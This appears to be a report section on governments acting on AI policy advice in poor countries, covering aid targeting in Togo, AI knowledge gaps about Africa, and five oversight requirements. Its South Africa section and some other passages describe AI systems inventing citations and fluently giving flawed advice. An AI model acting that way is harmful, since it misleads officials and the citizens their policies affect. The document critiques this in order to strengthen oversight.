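Togo's emergency programme shows what a government can do from a distance when it has no register of poor households. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) tested the phone-based method in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas, where there was money for 29 percent of people. The method missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent. Choosing whole areas would have missed 61 to 67 percent, choosing people at random about 70 percent, and the programme's original rule, which paid people in informal jobs, 78 percent.

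A good register would have done even better. In a simulation for the whole country, phone data missed 50 percent of the poor, while an up-to-date proxy means test missed 37 percent. Villagers and chiefs did not choose recipients in the study, so it can't show whether phone data are better than local knowledge. People without phones could not receive the money, and they are likely to be among the poorest.

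The method also went out of date quickly. When the phone records or the model were about 18 months old, the share of aid going to the right people fell by 10 to 14 percent. This loss was nearly as large as the method's advantage over choosing by area. Aiken and colleagues trained the model on a phone survey from just before the programme expanded, so it depended on fresh information from local people.

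Across these studies, central data usually gave better estimates of long-term poverty, while local people were better at noticing recent misfortune and more likely to produce a list that their neighbours accepted. It is unclear how far this applies to choosing a policy, since a villager who knows exactly who is poor may not know whether lunches or uniforms would do more for attendance. Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a place helps with whole projects. *Culture, Policy, and Economic Development* (Bau, Lowes and Montero, 2025) finds that World Bank projects tend to do worse when the manager's cultural background does not match the place. But this is a correlation, and the Bank may send outsiders to more difficult places.

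### How officials weigh local advice

Officials value local knowledge highly. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked development bank staff and government officials from poor and middle-income countries to choose between pairs of imaginary programmes for raising school enrolment. Each description gave an estimated effect of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points, the margin of error, the type of study, where it took place, and whether a local expert recommended the programme. Most participants were attending workshops on impact evaluation, so they were probably more interested in formal evidence than the average official.

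In the December 2024 version of their study, Vivalt and colleagues report that policymakers would accept an effect 5.0 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. That is about as large as the median effect of 36 conditional cash transfer programmes on enrolment, which was 5.1 points. The policymakers preferred a programme tested in another region to one tested locally only if its estimated effect was at least 5.8 points higher.

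These figures are uncertain because the choices were hypothetical and the sample was small. They also measure how much officials trust local experts, which may be more than the experts deserve. The descriptions did not include how the expert had formed a view, and an expert who had only read the same study would add nothing to it. Local officials can also be badly wrong about their own areas. Vivalt and colleagues cite research in Ethiopia in which civil servants' beliefs about the people they served differed considerably from official statistics. Briefings reduced the gap.

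Policymakers would probably follow a local expert's advice over an AI system's conflicting advice unless the system forecast a large gain. Stating the forecast's uncertainty carefully might not help much. In an earlier draft of the study, development bank staff clearly preferred precise estimates, but policymakers gave precision little weight.

### What AI systems know about poor regions

A general-purpose model starts with much less information about a district in Ethiopia than about one in Ohio. Developers train most commercial models mainly on English and Western web pages, according to *Alignment Debt* (2025), and even Wikipedia has few articles about places in much of Africa. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than 0.2 percent on average.

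The effects show up in tests of factual knowledge. On *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts taken from Wikipedia, models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. North American material makes up 78 percent of the questions, so a model's overall score is a poor measure of how well it knows Africa. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), models also made more geographical mistakes about Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, than about New York.

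*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tests knowledge of time and place, found no such gap. The older open model Llama 3 did best on questions involving African countries, and its accuracy showed no clear pattern by national income. Knowing the time in Kampala is very different from knowing how the city's schools work, but the result shows that the size of the gap depends on the subject.

Models can also do badly because they don't understand the language well enough. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models were highly accurate about the United States but much less accurate about Ethiopia when the questions were in Amharic. The lower accuracy could reflect ignorance of Ethiopia, poor Amharic, or both.

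*NaijaFacts* (2026) tries to separate missing knowledge from language difficulties for facts about Nigeria, and finds that missing knowledge is the larger problem. Afri-MCQA, a test with 7,500 questions and answers written by native speakers of 15 African languages, suggests that language matters more. The tests use different questions, which may explain the disagreement.

Missing facts and a poor grasp of the language need different remedies. A ministry can partly make up for missing facts by giving the system its own reports and surveys, or by letting it search for them. That won't improve the system's Amharic, and a system that misunderstands Amharic could misread interviews that might contain what the reports left out.

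## What oversight and local participation to require

A system that misreads interviews in Amharic can still give useful advice if Amharic speakers check its conclusions. Past failures suggest five requirements for a government that acts on an AI recommendation, most of which would also improve human advice. They are a list of the conditions the policy needs, a forecast recorded before the policy begins, a rollout in stages, a local right to refuse, and an official who is accountable for the decision.

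### A list of conditions that local people check

The nutrition project in Bangladesh depended on mothers controlling the family's food, but nobody had listed that as a condition. Every AI recommendation should therefore come with a written list of the support factors the policy needs in the target setting. For school lunches, these might include clean water, somebody free to cook, a supplier who will deliver on credit, and pupils who miss school because they are hungry. Mechanism mapping is one way to draw up the list. Each entry should name the person who will check it and state what finding would count against the policy.

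Listing the conditions a policy depends on can also reveal excessive optimism. If a policy needs six conditions, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only 53 percent. An adviser who judged each condition separately could accept all six and still overlook how likely it is that at least one will fail.

Language models make the list more necessary because they can explain weak advice as fluently as good advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that this fluency makes the advice more credible. It warns that organizations that adopt such advice unchecked may carry out a chain of interventions based on false assumptions about causes. The paper proposes having several AI agents audit the advice. The agents may well catch gaps in the reasoning, but they can't tell from the capital whether a school's well is dry.

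The checks should be done by people who would notice problems, such as head teachers, cooks and parents. Before they see the list of possible failures, somebody should ask them in their own language how the policy might go wrong, because a ready-made list tends to limit what people think of. It is better to ask parents without the district officer in the room, because the officer's superiors may want the programme. This need not take long, since J-PAL's survey in Rwanda took two weeks.

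### A forecast recorded beforehand

If nobody writes down what a programme should achieve, its managers can usually find some success to report afterwards. Before the programme starts, the ministry should record the forecast effect with an 80 percent interval, the date of measurement, and the name of the person who will measure it. That person should not be one of the people running the programme, because managers of the groundnut scheme planted sunflowers to improve their acreage figures. The forecast should be for the programme as the ministry's own staff would deliver it.

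The record should also include the version of the AI model and the documents officials gave it. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a bad forecast came from the model or from a gap in those documents.

One ministry's record will be too short to show much about how reliable a system's forecasts are. In Vivalt's test, GPT-5.1's 80 percent intervals contained only 65 percent of results. Over ten decisions, a system with that rate would still have eight or more results fall within its intervals about a quarter of the time. Governments that use the same system could learn about its reliability much faster by publishing their forecasts and results in a shared register.

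### A staged start with a stopping rule

A pilot might have stopped the groundnut scheme, but pilots aren't always worth the wait, and a simple calculation can help a ministry decide. Suppose an AI system recommends school lunches, which will gain the country $10 million with probability 0.7 and lose it $8 million with probability 0.3. On average, adopting them at once is worth

0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $8 million = $4.6 million

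If a pilot always revealed whether lunches work, the ministry would go ahead only when they do. The average gain would then be 0.7 × $10 million, or $7 million. The pilot is worth up to $2.4 million, the expected loss it avoids. If the chance of success were 0.9, it would be worth only $0.8 million. It is worth most, about $4.4 million, when the chance is 0.44, because adopting lunches without a pilot is then no better on average than doing nothing, and no worse.

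Real pilots are less reliable. Suppose lunches raise attendance by 2 points if they work and not at all if they don't, and average attendance varies between schools with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 schools in each group, the measured gain has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the ministry drops the programme whenever the measured gain is below 1 point, it will make the wrong choice about one time in four. Following that rule is worth $4.5 million on average, slightly less than adopting at once.

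With 100 schools in each group, the ministry would make the wrong choice about 8 percent of the time, and the pilot would be worth about $1.7 million. If the ministry can afford only 20 per group, it should use a more lenient rule and stop the programme only if attendance is lower than in the comparison schools. The small pilot would then be worth about $0.5 million, because the ministry would rarely drop a programme that works. Officials should write the rule down before the first results arrive and decide who has the power to enforce it.

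The main objection to all this is delay. If the gains and losses are spread evenly over five years and a pilot takes up the first year, even a decisive pilot improves on immediate adoption by only $1 million, before subtracting the pilot's cost to the ministry. Starting everywhere and stopping after a year if lunches fail is worth more, with an average result of $6.5 million. Failure would then lose $1.6 million instead of $8 million.

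The ministry has to leave some districts out for the first year, preferably chosen by lottery, or it won't be able to tell whether the lunches worked. It also has to be able to stop the program if they didn't. If it spends most of the $8 million on building kitchens in the first few months, stopping later saves little. Kenya's contract teachers won permanent jobs, which are also hard to take back. A pilot is therefore most useful when the costs come early or the policy creates a group that will fight to keep it.

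Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a ministry is 95 percent sure that bed nets would save 700 more lives over the next year than the best other use of the money, and thinks they would save 300 fewer if it is wrong. Waiting a year for a pilot would lose an expected 665 lives and save an expected 15. The ministry should distribute the nets now and measure the results as it goes. Requiring a pilot for every AI recommendation would do great harm in cases like this, so the rule should require a staged start unless the ministry can show that waiting would do more harm than it prevents.

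Faster measurement would make stopping rules easier to use. IGC's *AI needs to focus on the systems that drive development* notes that evaluations in developing countries often arrive years late, and suggests that AI could help by running phone surveys and analysing data on attendance or medicine stocks as they come in. A ministry could then learn within weeks that half its schools were not serving lunch, but it would still need a comparison group to know whether the lunches raised attendance.

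Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* describes a longer sequence, in which the group gathers evidence during exploration, pilot, test, transition and scale. The transition stage deserves particular attention because government staff then take over from the designers, and many programmes weaken at that point. The group also evaluated Peru's $180 million investment in laptops for primary schools and found either no effect on learning or a negative one. A smaller first stage might have revealed this for much less money.

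### When many governments follow the same advice

A ministry that makes a mistake on its own harms one country. If ten ministries follow the same model, they could all make the same mistake, for instance because the model misread a trial or relied on published results that exaggerate the effect. The advice could also fail in just one country for a local reason, such as suppliers not delivering.

Suppose ten ministries each face the same odds as before, with a 0.3 chance of failure. The chance that all ten fail is 0.3 if the error is entirely shared, but 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, if errors are independent. The average total is $46 million either way, but the risk and the value of testing are very different.

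| | Fully shared error | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten fail | 30% | About 6 in a million |
| Chance that the ten lose money overall | 30% | About 5% |
| Value of a decisive pilot in one country | Up to $24 million | Up to $2.4 million |
| Value of decisive pilots in all ten | Up to $24 million | Up to $24 million |

One country's pilot is enough if every country shares the same error, so the others should wait for its result instead of running their own. But if errors are purely local, each ministry needs its own test, because success in one country is not evidence of success in another.

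Shared error also raises the question of who should pay for a pilot. If a decisive pilot costs $3 million and is worth only $2.4 million to each of the ten ministries, none would run it for itself, even though it could be worth $24 million to them together. A development bank or a regional body could reasonably pay for it, or the governments could require the company that sells the system to contribute.

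Most errors probably have a mixture of shared and local causes. Suppose there is a 12.5 percent chance that the advice has a flaw that would make it fail everywhere, and otherwise a 20 percent chance that it fails in any one country for local reasons. The overall chance of failure in each country is still 30 percent. A successful first pilot rules out the shared flaw, and the risk elsewhere falls to 20 percent. If the first pilot fails, the chance of success in a second country falls to about 47 percent. Adopting the advice there immediately would be worth only about $0.4 million, while a second pilot would be worth up to $4.3 million. It therefore makes sense to test in one place first and, if that pilot fails, to test again in a different kind of place.

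Different AI products may make the same errors. After the Trump administration announced new tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that multiple chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits, even though it led to high tariffs on some extremely poor countries that rarely buy American goods. This doesn't prove that officials used a chatbot, but it does show that a ministry that asks a second chatbot to confirm the first may get the same mistake twice.

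AI may also make officials' own judgements more alike. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report from a randomized trial that an AI tool may have reduced variation in how different people decide benefit claims. This consistency is good for claimants if the decisions are right, since similar cases should get similar answers. In policy advice, however, less disagreement among officials would make a shared error harder to notice.

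### A local right to refuse or amend

Farmers in colonial Malawi limited the harm from earth ridges by refusing to build them, while Tanzanian families whom officials ordered into villages had no such choice. People who know something the planners don't, whether or not they can explain it, can act on it only if they are free to refuse.

A district should be able to refuse a recommended policy without losing the money, or the right to refuse will mean little. The ministry could let a district that refuses school lunches spend the same sum on another programme to improve attendance. It should also ask districts why they refused. If 12 districts out of 40 refuse because no supplier will deliver there, the ministry has learned about a condition that was missing from its list.

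A district's right to make its own decisions needs limits. A district that opts out of vaccination during an epidemic puts its neighbours at risk, and a local majority should not be able to exclude a minority from a programme. In such cases the ministry could overrule the district, but it should have to publish its reasons.

Local elites may capture the decision. Evidence on who receives aid shows little capture in Indonesia but some favouritism by chiefs in Malawi, and the stakes are higher when a district is choosing a whole programme. A headman who owns the only grain store might favour lunches because he would supply them. Open meetings, a secret vote and a public list of who gets the contracts would all make capture harder. Central control wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, because national politicians may also favour suppliers they know.

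If a district amends the programme to give families take-home dry rice instead of serving a meal at school, it may remove the reason that lunches raised attendance. The ministry should record each change and ask for a new forecast. It also can't measure the programme's effect by comparing districts that accepted it with those that refused.

### Adapting the policy as it goes

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock would give local people a larger role. In *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem Driven Iterative Adaptation* (2013), they argue that governments often copy the outward form of successful foreign institutions without gaining the ability to do their work. For example, a country may pass a model procurement law and keep awarding contracts as before.

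Their alternative has four parts. Reformers start from a problem that local people recognize rather than a solution that worked elsewhere. Senior officials give them permission to experiment. They try small changes, find out quickly what happened and adjust. They involve many people across the organization, since a reform that only its leaders support tends to collapse when they leave.

A ministry following this approach would ask an AI system why children in a particular district miss school before asking which programme to buy. District staff might find that attendance falls mainly on market days, try a later start on those days for a month, and keep it if more pupils come. The system could suggest things to try and report how other countries handled similar problems. Less would depend on each piece of its advice, so a mistake would do less harm.

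Iteration works best when results appear quickly. Staff can see within a week whether the lunches arrived, but a 2-point change in attendance is hard to distinguish from chance in a few schools, and effects on learning may take years. If a district changes its programme every month, nobody can measure what any version achieved. A ministry could therefore sensibly iterate for several months to get the programme running properly, then keep the design fixed during a trial to find out whether it is worth running.

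### An official who answers for the decision

When several people share responsibility for checking advice, each may assume that somebody else has done it. In South Africa, for example, the Cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI, and the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The news outlet News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft, saying that the failure had damaged its credibility and was "not a mere technical issue".

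ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) describes the references as AI hallucinations, meaning an AI system made them up. Malatsi later explained how they got through, and the title of Whitehead (2026) sums up the account: *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. By then, the new draft had slipped to March 2027. Meanwhile, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the country does not appear among those with a national AI strategy.

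The case isn't unique. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-invented text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

South Africa had a minister who answered for the draft, but this did not prevent the mistake. A journalist found it after publication by looking up the sources the draft listed. A government should therefore name someone closer to the work to sign a statement that they have opened every source and seen the results of the local checks. It should also publish the recommendation with its evidence, which makes made-up references easy to find. A real trial from an unsuitable place is much harder to spot, because its reference will be correct.

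The named official also needs the authority to reject recommendations and the time to review them. An official who has one afternoon to approve forty recommendations can't review them properly, but will still be blamed if they fail.

### Whether human review works

Human review of outputs is the most common safeguard for government AI. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that this safeguard is quickly becoming the default in the United States, including in the White House's national framework and new state laws.

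*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds two basic problems. People often cannot do the checking that the policies expect of them. The policies also give false reassurance, so an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and leave the blame with whoever was supposed to correct it. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve both through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

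Green discusses decisions about individual cases, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Officials reviewing a policy recommendation usually have more time and can consult more people, which should help. But they get much less practice and feedback. Someone who decides benefit claims handles hundreds a year and may hear about mistakes on appeal, whereas a ministry may choose two or three school programmes in a decade and never find out what the alternatives would have achieved.

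Newer experiments suggest that over-reliance on AI is common but not inevitable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors if this took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. The report adds that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the design of the software and whether people are accountable for the result. Experiments with citizens and civil servants in the Netherlands found no such bias, although in one of them citizens were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype.

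The finding about favourable views complicates an obvious remedy, training officials to use AI. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned senior officials in Pakistan to AI training. The World Bank reports that the training increased deputy ministers' support for AI in policymaking and made them more likely to fund digital projects. Their subordinates, who received no training, also became more supportive. This may help adoption, but a course that mainly produces enthusiasm could make officials less inclined to look for errors.

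The kind of work matters too. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a field experiment in which generative AI made participants faster and better at a document task but lowered the quality of their work on a data task by 12 percent. Current models are much stronger, so the data result may no longer hold. But an AI recommendation involves both kinds of work, and an official who has found the summaries reliable may wrongly trust the forecasts as much. All these experiments tested narrower tasks than choosing a policy. The OECD lists over-reliance on AI in policy design among the risks that need more research.

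Formal review also misses advice that officials get informally. The World Bank's survey found that no low-income government in its sample had organization-wide licences for generative AI. Only 17 percent of low- and lower-middle-income governments had formal guidelines for civil servants, and another 48 percent were drafting them. There is still demand for AI. The same report cites a survey of 560 judicial workers in 96 countries, of whom 44 percent had used AI at work and 9 percent had received guidance on it.

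Banning officials' informal use of AI would probably lead them to hide it more, and officials who have to hide their use of a chatbot can't ask a colleague to check its answers. Warnings and pop-up notices have had little effect, according to the World Bank, because people get used to them and click through. It advises governments to study what staff already use AI for and to test their guidelines, since publishing them protects nobody by itself. A ministry could start by asking staff to add a one-line note to any policy paper they used AI for, with no penalty for disclosing it.

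A ministry can also test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by giving them, say, 20 old recommendations, half of them with a known flaw, such as advice to adopt the Kenyan lessons in Rwanda. If reviewers approve most of the flawed ones, the ministry shouldn't count their review as a safeguard. Reviewers would probably catch more mistakes if they wrote down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, because they would then have to explain any change of mind.

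### The 2026 evaluation playbooks

Two guides published in 2026 offer more detailed methods for testing AI in development work. One, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*, draws on 30 experts and divides evaluation into four levels. Evaluators check whether the AI system performs as intended, whether people keep using the product, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as health or learning.

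Each level has a minimum standard. At the first level, developers assemble 30 to 50 examples of how people will use the system, have experts review its answers, and set a pass mark before release. At the last level, evaluators compare users with similar people who lack the product and record its costs. They test one fixed version, or a small number of fixed versions, because a developer may update an AI product several times during a trial.

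J-PAL's playbook is organized around the decisions officials need to make. It advises them to work out how an AI programme is supposed to produce its effect, whether they can realistically carry it out, and how to expand it. J-PAL recommends randomized trials for each of these, including trials that compare AI with non-AI alternatives, but acknowledges that few studies of AI programmes have been completed.

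Both guides cover AI products that serve the public, such as a tutoring app or a health chatbot, but the four levels adapt fairly easily to advice for a ministry. The first set of examples could be 50 past policy choices whose results came out after the model's training ended, including some where the right answer was to do nothing. Frequent use would be a poor measure of success at the second level, since officials might consult the system often because its advice is what they want to hear. At the third level, evaluators could check whether officials make different choices and still catch errors. The fourth would require a trial that randomizes whether a government follows the AI's advice.

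The World Bank also recommends smaller contracts that a government can move to another supplier, because a few suppliers control much of the technology. A ministry that finds its system's forecasts are poor can act on that only if it is free to change suppliers.

### What existing rules cover

Existing AI rules mostly deal with decisions about individuals. Green's survey includes data-protection laws in Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa and Uganda that restrict decisions made solely by automated means. A Kenyan could invoke such a law if an algorithm alone refused them a loan. The law would be hard to apply to a minister who adopts school lunches on a chatbot's advice, because the minister makes the final decision and that decision concerns a policy, not a particular citizen's data.

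The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, encourages member states to use AI for development and to build institutions to govern it. As a strategy, it does not bind ministries. National guidelines on civil servants' use of generative AI are more likely to reach an official who asks a chatbot which programme to choose, but few poorer countries have them. In the World Bank's survey, 58 percent of low-income governments called the lack of AI policies and guidelines a constraint.

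Older laws may matter more, since general duties to consult the public or give reasons apply however a government reaches its decisions. Kenya's 2010 constitution, for example, makes public participation a principle of government, and courts there have struck down measures adopted without enough of it. A district that objected to an AI-recommended programme could argue that nobody had consulted its residents, without proving anything about the AI.

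Governments could introduce most of the five requirements without a new AI law. A finance ministry could withhold money for a large programme until it received the list of conditions, the forecast and the name of the responsible official. Donors could do the same for the projects they fund. The districts' right to refuse would be more secure if it were guaranteed in law, because a ministry that grants it by circular can withdraw it the same way.
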